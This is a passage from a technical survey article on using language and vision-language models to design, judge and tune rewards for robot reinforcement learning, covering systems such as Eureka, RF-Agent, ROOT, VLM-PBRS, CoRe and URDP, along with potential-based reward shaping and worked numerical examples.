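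With the full method, a real four-legged robot walked 34% faster and 20% farther than with a human-designed reward and physics settings. On a robot hand, the best policy rotated a cube nearly 300% more times than the human-designed one. People still had to test the candidates on hardware, because policies trained under different physics are hard to compare in simulation.

### Wider searches

Eureka builds each new batch on the best reward so far, which can trap the search if that reward is a dead end. RF-Agent keeps every reward it has tried in a tree. Each node holds a reward program, the idea behind it, its success score and its training statistics. To decide which node to develop, the system adds up

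normalised score + λ × (bonus for few visits + model's own estimate)

The last part is the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. It helps early on, when the scores may all be too close to zero to guide the search. The factor λ shrinks over time, so the search moves from exploring new rewards to improving the best ones.

The language model then writes a new reward by changing the terms, changing only the weights, borrowing from high-scoring rewards, reasoning over the revisions that led to this node, or deliberately trying something different. The system trains a policy on the new reward and passes the resulting score back up the tree.

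In *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the language model maintains a pool of named reward terms instead of whole programs, and can add, delete, modify or rewrite terms. In each round, the system trains policies on three variants of the pool. It then merges the terms from variants that score close enough to the previous best. If none does, it returns to the earlier pool.

MLREF sets the weights by combining the model's proposals with the correlation between each term's value and the success score during training. This correlation can mislead because, as a robot learns to run, any term that grows with speed will rise along with success, whether or not it helped the robot learn. A numerical search can also set the weights once the terms are fixed.

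Both studies tested 17 simulated tasks, seven from the Isaac Gym simulator and ten that need two robot hands. On the first seven, RF-Agent and Eureka each tried 80 rewards per task. MLREF trained with 81, in three separate searches of 27, and kept the best result. The table shows average scores, scaled so that 0 is the result of training on the success score alone and 1 is the result of training on an expert's reward. The averages without the cabinet task are recalculated from the published task scores.

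| Language model | Tasks | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All seven | 0.63 | 1.70 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | Without cabinet | 0.83 | 1.25 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | All seven | 2.00 | 2.68 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | Without cabinet | 1.19 | 1.34 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | All seven | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Without cabinet | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.56 |

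The cabinet task, in which a robot arm opens a door, distorts the averages because the expert's reward barely works on it. Training with the expert's reward scores 0.11 and training on the success score alone scores 0.04, so a method that reaches 0.79 counts as almost 11 times as good as the expert. Without this task, MLREF's reported lead of 25% over the next best method disappears, and plain Eureka is slightly ahead.

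On the ten two-handed tasks, Gao and colleagues allowed 512 rewards per task and used only GPT-4o-mini. RF-Agent did clearly better than Eureka, which reached less than half of the expert's success rate on three tasks. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and about 80 rewards per task, Eureka averaged 66% success, RF-Agent 65% and MLREF 71%. MLREF had the best result on only two of the ten tasks, and several results varied widely between seeds.

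A more elaborate search seems to help most when the language model is weak. On the six tasks without the cabinet, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o raised Eureka from 0.83 to 1.19, almost as much as adding tree search did. When Liu and colleagues ran MLREF with GPT-4o on three tasks, its performance fell to 41% of the original on average. Removing the pool of terms instead lowered it to 73%. Some of the reduced versions also selected rewards that looked good during the search but did worse in final training, which suggests overfitting.

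### Continuing from the previous policy

All these searches train every policy from scratch. Huang and colleagues' system, ROSKA, instead starts each round from the best policy so far. Simply copying that policy can backfire, because a network that has settled on one behaviour may be slow to learn another. ROSKA therefore mixes in random parameters:

θ = α θ_best + (1 − α) θ_random

Here θ stands for the policy network's parameters, and α is the share kept from the previous policy. For each new reward, the system tries 12 mixtures in short training runs and continues from the best one.

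ROSKA used GPT-4o to write five rounds of six rewards for each of six simulated tasks. It used 80,300 training epochs (rounds of collecting experience and updating the policy) per task, while Eureka used 90,000 for the same number of rewards. ROSKA scored higher than Eureka on all six tasks, including 24.34 versus 9.56 for a hand turning an object and 9.10 versus 7.24 for a running humanoid. Its average gain over Eureka was 95% on a scale relative to expert rewards.

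Part of this gain may come from longer training. ROSKA's final policy can inherit up to 15,000 epochs of training over five rounds, while each of Eureka's policies trains for only 3,000. When Liu and colleagues trained final policies for 20,000 epochs, those using Eureka's rewards scored 12.35 on a four-legged running task, slightly above ROSKA's 12.07. On the object-turning hand task, they scored 17.11, well below ROSKA's score. The two studies used different language models, so this is only a rough check.

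In ROSKA, a reward only has to improve an inherited policy that already has some skill, so it may not be suitable for training another robot from scratch.

Chang, Lin and colleagues (2026) extended this approach in *Master Skill Learning with Policy-Grounded Synergy of LLM-based Reward Shaping and Exploring*. Their system, PoRSE, uses the language model to write a reward and list a few features that matter to the task. The robot earns a bonus for reaching new combinations of those features, which encourages useful exploration. The system tries different weights on the reward and the bonus as the policy improves.

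PoRSE had the best results on 23 of 24 simulated tasks. On a task that requires opening a door inward, it reached 97% success, while the reward alone and an exploration bonus alone both reached 0% after 3,000 epochs. On a difficult two-handed catching task, it reached 25%, while both alternatives again reached 0%.

The language model's choice of features may not explain most of PoRSE's gain over earlier methods. With randomly chosen features, PoRSE still beat those methods on three tasks, though it did worse than with the model's choices. Removing the inherited policy caused the largest drops in performance, including one of 95% on the catching task.

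### When there is no success score

The loop needs a success score, which some tasks don't have. It is easy to measure how far a robot has run but harder to measure whether it moves like a crab.

Cardenoso and Caarls' system, LEARN-Opt, has the language model write the success measures too. Given text descriptions of the robot and the goal, it trains policies on several candidate rewards and records the robot's movements as raw numbers. The model then writes the measures, applies them to the recordings and ranks the candidates. The final rewards matched or beat Eureka's, and cheap models sometimes found rewards as good as those from larger ones. However, the average candidate failed, so the search had to run several times to find a good one.

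Huang and colleagues had the same trouble with ROSKA. The same prompt could produce very different rewards, and for the humanoid, sometimes no reward in the first batch worked. A success score supplied by a person at least exposes bad candidates. But a language model that misunderstands the task can write a wrong reward and then a success measure that rates it highly.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses video to judge behaviour that is easier to recognise than to measure. The user asks for a movement, such as a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together. After each training run, Gemini 3.1 Pro watches video of the robot and describes what is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then decides which earlier reward to return to and what to change. It does this in three separate roles, which propose a change, criticise it and make the decision. ROOT also records failed attempts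 so that the model can learn from them.

The study compared ROOT with five other methods on seven simulated tasks. Training with each candidate reward took between 20 million and 98 million simulation steps, depending on the simulator and task. Sadikoglu and colleagues compared training time on two tasks, and ROOT used less than Eureka on both. The table shows how well the robots matched the requested stepping pattern, with scores computed from the simulator rather than by the video model.

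| Requested movement | ROOT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Trot | 86.8% | 79.6% (Eureka) |
| Pace | 78.4% | 77.5% (Text2Reward) |
| Canter | 70.5% | 70.8% (LAPP) |
| Sideways crab crawl | 47.7% | 65.2% (Text2Reward) |
| Spider creep | 35.5% | 54.4% (LAPP) |

LAPP learns a reward from a language model's preferences between recorded movements. ROOT ranked first or second on every task, including two simple running tasks, while each of the other methods did badly on some. People who compared videos of the canter, crab crawl and spider creep modestly favored ROOT's version, choosing it in 51% to 63% of comparisons.

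Removing the history of earlier attempts cut average accuracy on those three movements from 51% to 11%, and also removing the video feedback cut it to 2%. The scores come from one selected policy per task, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the whole search were repeated.

Video models can also be poor judges. A panel of three such models gave LAPP's trotting robot 3.94 out of 5 for matching the request, although it scored 0% on the simulator's measure. ROOT's own trot carried over to a real Unitree Go2 robot. The robot stepped more regularly than it did with the manufacturer's controller, although its diagonal legs were slightly less well synchronised on average.

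### A coding agent that ran the experiments

In the systems above, a fixed program runs the search and calls the language model at set points. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, can manage the search itself. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's model, did this for a simulated four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands on rough ground. The agent ran more than 70 experiments in 14 rounds on four graphics cards.

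People set the goal and usually chose the broad topic of each phase. For example, they told the agent to tune two kinds of policy and to consult public code for terrain settings. The agent decided the details. It read the logs, looked for the likely cause of a problem, edited the code or the reward weights, started new runs and stopped those that had frozen. It also decided to concentrate on one kind of policy after the other kept failing to make progress.

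The agent spent much of this work finding out why training kept freezing, rather than on rewards. After ruling out several explanations, it traced the problem to boxes and stair-like shapes in the terrain. Smoother ground made long runs possible but also removed obstacles that a robot meant for rough terrain might need to handle.

The agent then copied four reward terms from public code. They encouraged diagonal steps, similar time in the air for each foot, symmetrical joint movements, and feet on the ground when there was no command to move. At first the agent combined them with heavy penalties, and the robot collapsed immediately. Moderate penalties worked much better.

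Later, the agent returned the penalties on body height and tilt to the higher values from the failed runs, and this time they helped. By then it had increased the weights on following speed commands and was using a much smaller penalty on contact forces. Whether a penalty is too large can depend on the other weights.

The best run had a velocity error of 0.263, down from 0.29 in the eighth round, and the robot stayed upright until the time limit in 97% of episodes. When the agent increased the two weights on following commands from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4, the total reward rose from 153 to 174, but the velocity error worsened to 0.282. Choosing between these runs by total reward would have favored the worse one, so Khandelwal and Gupta compared runs by velocity error, which does not depend on the weights.

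They report reproducing the best result five times, with an error of 0.263 each time. Such exact agreement suggests that the runs used the same random seed. If so, the repeated runs do not establish that this reward is better than the previous round's, which had an error of 0.266. The study also did not include a human researcher working on the same problem for comparison, so it is unclear whether a person would have found a better policy or found one sooner.

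## Adding rewards for partial progress without changing the goal

Many terms in these reward programs give credit for partial progress instead of the result the designer wants. Researchers call this reward shaping. Designers add these terms because a robot may learn almost nothing from the success score alone, as happened with the hand that turned an object.

Suppose a robot has to choose correctly between two branches ten times in a row and earns a reward only at the end. A robot that chooses at random succeeds about once in 1,024 episodes. All the other episodes return zero, so the training algorithm gets the same signal from nine correct choices as from none. After the first success, it still has to determine which actions mattered. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) shows that learning can then depend heavily on luck.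 In some runs, a simulated robot arm reached the goal by chance and quickly learned the task. In many others, it never reached the goal, and the return stayed at zero throughout training.

A careless progress reward can be worse than none. Suppose a robot must go from A through B to C, where it earns 10 points and the episode ends. To speed up learning, the designer adds 1 point for every move from A to B but charges nothing for moving back. With γ = 0.99, going straight to C returns 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. A robot that shuttles between A and B for ever earns a point on every second step, which returns

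1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50.3

The best policy under this reward never reaches C. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported a well-known case in which an agent rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect rewards indefinitely. Rewarding each stage only on first arrival would stop the shuttling, but there is also a general solution.

### A progress reward that cancels out

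Ng, Harada and Russell found it in 1999, and Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, restate and extend their theorem. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, that estimates how good the state is. When the robot moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem says that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the potentials are. To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one as usual:

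[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. This continues down the line, so only the two ends of the sum remain. If G is the original return and the episode ends in state s_T after T steps,

shaped return = G − Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T)

The designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, which removes the last term. The robot's actions cannot change Φ(s₀), because it depends only on where the robot starts. Every policy's expected return therefore falls by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Similarly, from any later state s, the expected return of every available action falls by Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

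In the example, let Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(A) = Φ(C) = 0. Moving from A to B now gives a progress reward of 0.99, and moving back gives a penalty of 1. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted by 0.99, and a full loop returns 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0. Going from A through B to C returns 0.99 + 0.99 × (10 − 1) = 9.9, the same as with no progress reward.

| Behaviour | Success reward only | Careless progress reward | Potential-based reward |
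|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to C | 9.9 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| Shuttling for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 0 |

### When the guarantee holds

The shaping reward must use the same γ as the return. If the designer leaves γ out of F in the example, moving to B gives a reward of 1 and moving back gives −1. The −1 comes a step later and is discounted, so each loop has a net gain of 0.01. This is harmless when Φ(B) is 1, but when Φ(B) is 100, moving back and forth returns about 50, more than the 10.9 from going straight to C.

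Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, use two different discounts on purpose. They compute F with γ but discount the return by γρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The potentials of later states then no longer cancel. The state k steps ahead keeps a weight of

γ(1 − ρ)(γρ)ᵏ⁻¹

This makes the return depend on when progress happens, which is the intent for training language agents, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the added rewards leave the goal unchanged.

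Final states need a potential of zero because the robot can often influence how an episode ends. If a crash ends the episode in a state with a potential of 5, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) rewards the robot for crashing there.

The theorem also covers only the best policy, not how quickly training finds it. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) note that a terrible potential can slow learning and send exploration in the wrong direction. The slides also give the other half of the theorem, which is that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one task.

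Devlin and Kudenko proved that Φ can change during training without changing the goal, even if it never settles. When the robot leaves a state, the program must subtract the potential that state had when the robot arrived, even if Φ has changed since. Otherwise, if Φ(B) is 1 when the robot arrives and the program changes it to 0 before the robot leaves, the robot gains 0.99 for entering B and loses nothing for leaving, so it can again collect reward by repeating the loop.

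They tested the result in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Every time the agent entered a square, the program gave that square a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the random potentials tended to be higher in squares farther from the goal. Across 100 repetitions of each version, the agents still learned the 41-step route, although they took longer to learn it than agents without shaping.

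### How this differs from changing a weight

Changing a reward weight generally changes the best policy. In the passage example, raising the weight on wall contacts from 1 to 3 made the robot switch from the fast route to the careful one. A potential-based term cannot cause such a switch, because both routes start in the same state and the term subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from their returns. This holds even if the designer multiplies every potential by ten. The designer can therefore change Φ during training without changing the goal.

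For the same reason, a potential cannot define what the robot should achieve. If the designer of the passage robot moved progress from the weighted sum to Φ, the progress reward would cancel out. Only the penalty for contacts would remain, and the robot would do best by staying still. Terms that describe what the designer wants therefore need ordinary weights, and potentials are suitable for hints about how to achieve it.

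### Asking a vision-language model how far the robot has got

Designers can write Φ by hand, for example as the negative distance to the goal. Φ is harder to write for a task like folding cloth, but a vision-language model can estimate from a camera image how close the cloth is to being folded.

Models are more accurate at comparing two states than at placing one on a scale. Zhao and colleagues showed seven models pairs of partly completed attempts at simulated household and science tasks, and the models picked the one that was further along 92.5% of the time (chance was 50%). When matching a single attempt to a list of milestones, they were right 74.7% of the time (chance was 15% to 20%). The models received text descriptions, so the results provide little evidence of how well they judge images.

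Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, turned comparisons of camera images into a reward. The vision-language model looks at two images and says which is closer to the goal. A small network then learns a score r for each image, so that

P(image i is better than image j) = exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j)))

fits the model's answers. A lead of 1 in the score corresponds to a 73% chance of being judged better. Once trained, the network can score every step of an episode without another call to the large model.

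RL-VLM-F uses r directly as the reward, so the robot receives reward at every step for being in a state that looks good. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes this kind of direct shaping, which rewards a high value of Φ, from potential-based shaping, which rewards an increase in Φ. *MVR* notes that researchers commonly add a vision-language model's scores directly to the task reward, which can change the best policy.

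### VLM-PBRS: using the score as a potential

Müller and Kudenko's system, VLM-PBRS, learns r in much the same way but uses it as a potential:

Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s)), or 0 if s is a final state

The function σ maps the score to the range from 0 to 1. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, but the potential drops to zero there, so capping the potential at 0.9 leaves a net reward of at least 0.1 for finishing. The system regularly requests new labels as the robot explores. After each update of Φ, it recalculates the shaping rewards in SAC's stored experience.

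The guarantee allowed them to use small models that often gave wrong answers. They measured the error rate by having the models compare images from expert demonstrations, where always choosing the second image would have been right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Model | Correct labels | Learning compared with success reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) | 59% | Faster |
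| Open a window | Ovis2 | 55% | Faster |
| Open a door | Ovis2 | 49% | Slightly faster |
| Open a drawer | Ovis2 | 48% | Slightly faster |
| Open a microwave | Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) | 75% | Faster |
| Turn on a burner | Qwen3-VL | 70% | Faster |
| Flip a light switch | Qwen3-VL | 60% | Faster |

Ovis2 chose the second image in more than 80% of its answers, although every pair appeared in both orders. Better labels did not guarantee easier learning across different robots. The last three tasks, set in a cluttered simulated kitchen, had better labels than the button and window tasks, but training on them was slower and less reliable.

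Müller and Kudenko also ran RL-VLM-F with the true success reward added. This combination helped about as much as VLM-PBRS on the window and microwave tasks, but it kept the robot from learning a good policy on the button, burner and light switch tasks. On the button task, the robot even learned faster with VLM-PBRS than with a detailed reward written by people.

In another test on the door task, they replaced the model with a program that got a chosen share of the labels right. The robot learned clearly more efficiently when at least 60% of the labels were correct. When every label was wrong, it did worse early in training than a robot trained without shaping, but it still learned the task and eventually did better. Wrong labels contain no useful advice about the door, so some of the gain probably comes from extra exploration rather than the model's knowledge.

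VLM-PBRS still needs a reliable success signal to add its rewards to. A simulator can easily supply one, but on a physical robot the signal has to come from a sensor or a person.

### VLM-AR3L: rewarding the direction of change

Using a potential assumes that states can be ordered by how close they are to the goal. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, built a small task, RingWorld, where states have no such order. The agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop, so no position is further along than all the others. An agent trained on scores for single states did not learn the task, but one trained on comparisons between earlier and later states did.

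Their system averages the two kinds of reward:

reward = 0.5 × score of the current image + 0.5 × (+1 for progress, −1 for regress, 0 if unclear)

A second small network compares the current image with one from 16 steps earlier. It compares them in both orders and outputs 0 if the results conflict.

This reward can give a positive total for every lap of a ring, as RingWorld requires. It is therefore not potential-based, because a potential-based reward with positive potentials adds up to zero or less around any loop. Nothing in the formula prevents the agent from going in circles on tasks where that is a mistake.

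With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F both reached 100% success on a pole-balancing task and five robot tasks, so the results give little reason to add the comparisons for short robot tasks. VLM-AR3L did better on four tasks in the video game Minecraft. The gap was widest for milking a cow, where it succeeded in 95% of attempts and RL-VLM-F in 50%. On the other three tasks, it succeeded in 52% to 85% of attempts, compared with 29% to 53% for RL-VLM-F. Each figure comes from three seeds with five test episodes each, taken at the best point in training.

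### CoRe: code plus a learned correction

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) combines a reward program with a learned image score. GPT-4.1 mini writes the program, as in Eureka, from a description of the task and its state variables. The image score, called the residual reward, is meant to capture whatever the program leaves out. The system limits each part to between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds the two.

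CoRe also changes how the search picks the best program. Eureka chooses by success. In a hammering task, this can favour a program that weights the nail's position heavily, and the robot may then drive in the nail with the hammer's handle. CoRe instead has Gemini 2.0 Flash compare pairs of short videos, and keeps the program whose scores best match the model's preferences. This lets it check a candidate without training a policy on it.

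The handle trick also appeared in policies trained on the simulator's own success reward. Potential-based shaping would not have prevented the trick, because it does not change which policy is best under whatever success reward the designer supplies.

Across seven simulated tasks with rigid objects, policies trained with the program alone succeeded 83% of the time on average, and those trained with the image score alone succeeded 59% of the time. Using both raised the average to 99%, about the same as with a reward written by people. Hammering improved the most, from 54% with the program and 49% with the image score to 98% with both. Ni and colleagues then ran policies on a real robot arm, 20 times per task. CoRe's policy succeeded in 80% of hammering attempts, compared with 35% for the best other method.

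The model was allowed to give no preference. When comparing videos, it chose correctly 51.5% of the time, chose incorrectly 15.0%, and gave no preference 33.5%, so about 77% of its choices were correct. With single images, about 73% were correct. CoRe trains the image score only on comparisons where the model gives a preference.

The theorem does not apply to CoRe because CoRe simply adds its two rewards. The evidence that it avoids unwanted behaviour comes from these tests, and each simulated result averages only three runs.

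### How reliable are the judges?

In *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), the vision-language model watches a whole episode and gives it one score. The paper's benchmark contains 2,831 episodes from 14 types of real robot, each with a progress score from 1 to 5 that people checked. None of the 22 models tested did well across all the tasks. Newer models may do better, but *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar weaknesses, including poor judgement of where objects are.

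A reward model's accuracy on recorded episodes is a useful guide to how well it will train a robot. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy it trained. They also found that policies trained on predicted progress did nearly as well as policies trained on true success, while policies trained on predictions of only success or failure did much worse. One possible reason is that a progress score that is off by one level still gives partial credit in roughly the right place.

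Robot datasets contain mostly successes, which makes it hard to teach a model what failure looks like. Lee and colleagues made failure examples from successful videos by changing the instruction, so that the robot appeared to have done the wrong task, or by cutting the video short. They trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 45,000 scored episodes. The two ranked first and fourth on the benchmark, ahead of much larger models.

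They then used rewards from the 8-billion-parameter model to train a physical robot. The robot succeeded more often than it did with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robots. Rewards from people still worked best, but the new model closed much of the gap.

### Why rewarding failure does particular harm

A model that detects success can miss a real success or accept a failure (a false positive). In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to fit a nut onto a peg. The model often gave false positives by marking the task complete too early, sometimes when the robot had only picked up the nut. Over five seeds, the model's reward rose steadily during training, but the robot never completed the task.

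Random mistakes alone would not cause this. Let p be the share of episodes in which a policy really succeeds, m the share of successes the model misses, and f the share of failures it accepts. The average reward is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − m − f)p

If m and f are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, a policy that succeeds more often earns more reward. The errors weaken the reward signal but don't change which policy is best.

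f depends on how the robot fails. Suppose a partly trained robot can always lift the nut, but when it tries to fit the nut, it succeeds 40% of the time and drops it otherwise. The model accepts 60% of episodes that end with the nut lifted but not fitted, 90% of real successes and no dropped nuts. Lifting the nut and stopping earns 0.60 on average, while trying to fit it earns 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the robot learns to stop after lifting. Training then produces more of the failures that the model accepts, and f rises well above its value in any earlier test.

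Missed successes don't reward the robot for doing the wrong thing. If the model missed half of all successes but accepted no failures, trying to fit the nut would earn 0.20 and stopping would earn 0. The robot would still learn to fit the nut, but more slowly. A model that missed every success would be useless, because the robot would earn nothing.

*SOLE-R1* (2026) describes the same problem with today's strongest models, in which policies exploit the judging model's perceptual errors instead of solving the task. Potential-based shaping does not prevent this when the same model also judges success, because the goal it preserves is then to satisfy that model's judgement.

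Gumbsch and colleagues' method, Demo2Reward, reduces false positives by rewriting the model's instructions before training begins. It uses 3 to 10 demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. Cutting each demonstration off at every step produces many clips of unfinished attempts. A second vision-language model sees examples of the judge's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which the system keeps if it raises

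share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

With this weighting, rejecting one more percentage point of failures counts as much as going from accepting no successes to accepting all of them. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and a search that finds such an instruction rarely goes on to find a better one. The system runs several independent searches of 100 steps each and keeps the best result.

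Gumbsch and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B to judge each episode once, at the end. Across their simulated tasks, the rewritten instructions led to better policies than the original instructions did. When a real robot arm had to put a lid on a pot, policies trained on the model's judgments did about as well as those trained on true success labels.

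## Finding the numerical weights

After choosing the reward terms, a designer still has to set a numerical weight for each one. Language models are often good at judging which terms should matter more, and which weight is causing the problem when the robot misbehaves. Choosing the size of a weight is harder, because it depends on the scales of the terms and on what the robot can do, and a task description rarely includes those facts.

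*SUN* (2026) is a system in which language models manage a robot's training. Before any training, a language model sets the weights for one stage of the task based only on priority, according to each term's role. The model's instructions suggest weights of 1.0 to 1.5 for terms that only hold something in place. The system divides the reward by the sum of the weights, so only their ratios matter. This narrow range can work only if the terms already have similar scales.

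A reward can fail mainly because its weights are wrong. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* found that changing only the weights could make nearly every reward the language model wrote, including those that trained poor drivers, agree almost perfectly with a good reward. That test fitted the weights to a known good reward, which a designer normally doesn't have.

### ERFSL: balance the terms, then search

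Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers*, had GPT-4o do the whole job for a simulated team of underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors. The vehicles must not collide or leave the area, they must reach the sensors before data overflows, and they should use little energy. The system, ERFSL, works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes a separate reward term for each requirement.
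2. A "reward critic" tests each term alone and corrects its code. This critic is GPT-4o with a checklist, not the network that estimates returns.
3. GPT-4o estimates how large each term will be and chooses first weights that bring the terms to a similar size.
4. The system trains policies with five sets of weights, summarises the logs in words, and asks GPT-4o for five new sets. It repeats this until a policy meets the requirements.

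Checking reward terms one at a time catches errors that no weight can fix. Xie and colleagues reversed a sign so that the collision penalty rewarded collisions. The critic found the error, but a version modelled on Eureka, which received the whole reward at once, left the sign unchanged and halved the weight on energy, even when told in the prompt that the code contained errors.

The third step, magnitude balancing, sets each weight to

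wᵢ = c / mᵢ

where mᵢ is the typical size of term i and c is the same for every term. The estimates can be rough. In the example that Xie and colleagues print, the collision term is about 0.018 and the energy term about 200, so equal contributions would need a collision weight some 11,000 times the energy weight. The example weights, 50 and 0.1, are only 500 times apart.

In the fourth step, GPT-4o first describes its proposed changes in words, such as raising one weight fivefold or combining the changes from two earlier sets. A separate request turns these proposals into numbers. The logs are also summarized in plain words. For example, a drop in average overflows from 7.07 to 6.67 is summarized as a slight fall to a level that is still high.

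### One round with numbers

Suppose the robot in the passage example also pays for the energy it uses. A typical run makes 100 units of progress, touches the wall 10 times and uses 2,000 joules. To make each term worth about 100, the model sets the weights to 1 for progress, 10 for contacts and 0.05 for energy:

return = progress − 10 × contacts − 0.05 × energy

After training, the robot barely moves. It makes 10 units of progress, has no contacts and uses 100 joules. Balancing caused this by making each of the two penalties as large as the one reward, so almost any real attempt gets a negative total reward.

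The log is enough to infer that a penalty is too strong, but not which one or by how much, so the model proposes several revisions. The table shows the return of three behaviours under each revision. The careful route makes 80 units of progress with 2 contacts and 1,600 joules, and the fast route makes 100 units with 12 contacts and 2,000 joules.

| Contact weight | Energy weight | Barely moving | Careful route | Fast route |
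|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | **5** | −20 | −120 |
| 5 | 0.05 | **5** | −10 | −60 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 7.5 | **20** | −70 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 9 | **44** | −40 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 9 | 62 | **68** |

With the energy weight halved, the robot moves down the passage carefully. Halving the contact weight does not help, and neither would removing it, because the careful route would then return 0 and barely moving would still return 5. Cutting both weights sharply goes too far, and the robot takes the fast route with its 12 contacts. The next round would start from the third or fourth row and make smaller changes.

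### How many rounds ERFSL needed

The table gives the number of rounds before a policy met the requirements, averaged over five repetitions. Zero means the first weights were good enough.

| Starting weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with raw logs | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.4 | not reported | not reported |
| Not balanced | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Energy weight 500 times too high | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.6 |

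Balancing worked better here than in the passage example. Two of the five initial sets of weights already gave Pareto-optimal results, one favouring quick data collection and the other low energy use. GPT-4o mini could not do the balancing properly but could still run the search.

GPT-4o took 5.2 rounds, or about 26 training runs at five per round, to correct the energy weight that was 500 times too high. A short script that kept dividing this weight by five would need only about four rounds, because four cuts shrink it by a factor of 625. However, the script would have to know which weight to cut, which GPT-4o worked out from the logs. Xie and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a Eureka-style search, which took small, random steps and tended to raise other weights instead of lowering the energy penalty. They did not test a simple script or a numerical optimiser, and all the results come from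 one task.

### URDP: a numerical optimiser chooses the numbers

Alternatively, the language model can write only the reward terms, and a numerical optimisation algorithm can set their weights. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best settings when each test takes a lot of time or computation. Each test consists of training a policy with weights w and measuring its success score, F(w).

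From the tests so far, the method builds a statistical model that predicts F for untested weights and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tests the weights with the largest expected improvement,

EI(w) = E[max(0, F(w) − F_best)]

where F_best is the highest score so far. Suppose the best policy succeeds 60% of the time. One candidate is almost certain to reach 62%, an expected improvement of 2 points. Another is equally likely to reach 40% or 80%. A result of 40% adds nothing and a result of 80% adds 20 points, so its expected improvement is 10 points and the method tests it first.

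Yang and colleagues' system, URDP, alternates between writing reward terms and tuning their numbers. DeepSeek-V3 writes 16 reward programs, and URDP discards near-duplicates before training anything. Bayesian optimisation then tunes the numbers in each remaining program, with more trials for programs whose terms are unusual. URDP returns the results to the language model and instructs it to improve the terms without changing the numbers.

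The study compared URDP with Eureka on 35 simulated tasks. The table shows how many training runs each needed to reach similar scores, then the scores when Eureka was limited to the number of runs URDP used. Isaac Gym scores are relative to an expert's reward, which scores 1. The other scores are success rates.

| Tasks | Runs, Eureka | Runs, URDP | Score with equal runs, Eureka | Score with equal runs, URDP |
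|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym (9 tasks) | 68.7 | 39.5 | 1.61 | 3.42 |
| Two robot hands (20 tasks) | 80.1 | 57.8 | 46.6% | 67.5% |
| ManiSkill2 (6 tasks) | 98.7 | 32.3 | 44.9% | 79.2% |

Over all 35 tasks, URDP used about 40% fewer runs. The cabinet task again accounts for much of the Isaac Gym average. Without that task, the published task scores average 1.65 for URDP and 1.20 for Eureka.

URDP mostly found good rewards in fewer runs than Eureka, rather than finding better ones. With enough runs, Eureka came close to URDP's score on nearly every task. On the task where a robot hand turns an object, Eureka scored 1.79 after 105 runs and URDP scored 1.82 after 33.

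Some of the saving comes from discarding duplicates, so the most direct evidence about the weights is an ablation, a test that changes one part of the system. Yang and colleagues kept the separate tuning stage but had the language model choose the weights. With the same number of training runs, this version did worse than URDP on the six tasks compared. Scores also fell when the model wrote the reward terms and weights together. URDP's own variant of Bayesian optimisation mattered less. On the Isaac Gym tasks, it needed about 80% as many runs as standard Bayesian optimisation.

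### What goes wrong when a language model tunes numbers

Eureka's attempts at a running humanoid show one way that a language model can fail. The reward had two terms:

reward = a × speed + exp(−k × |speed − average speed|)

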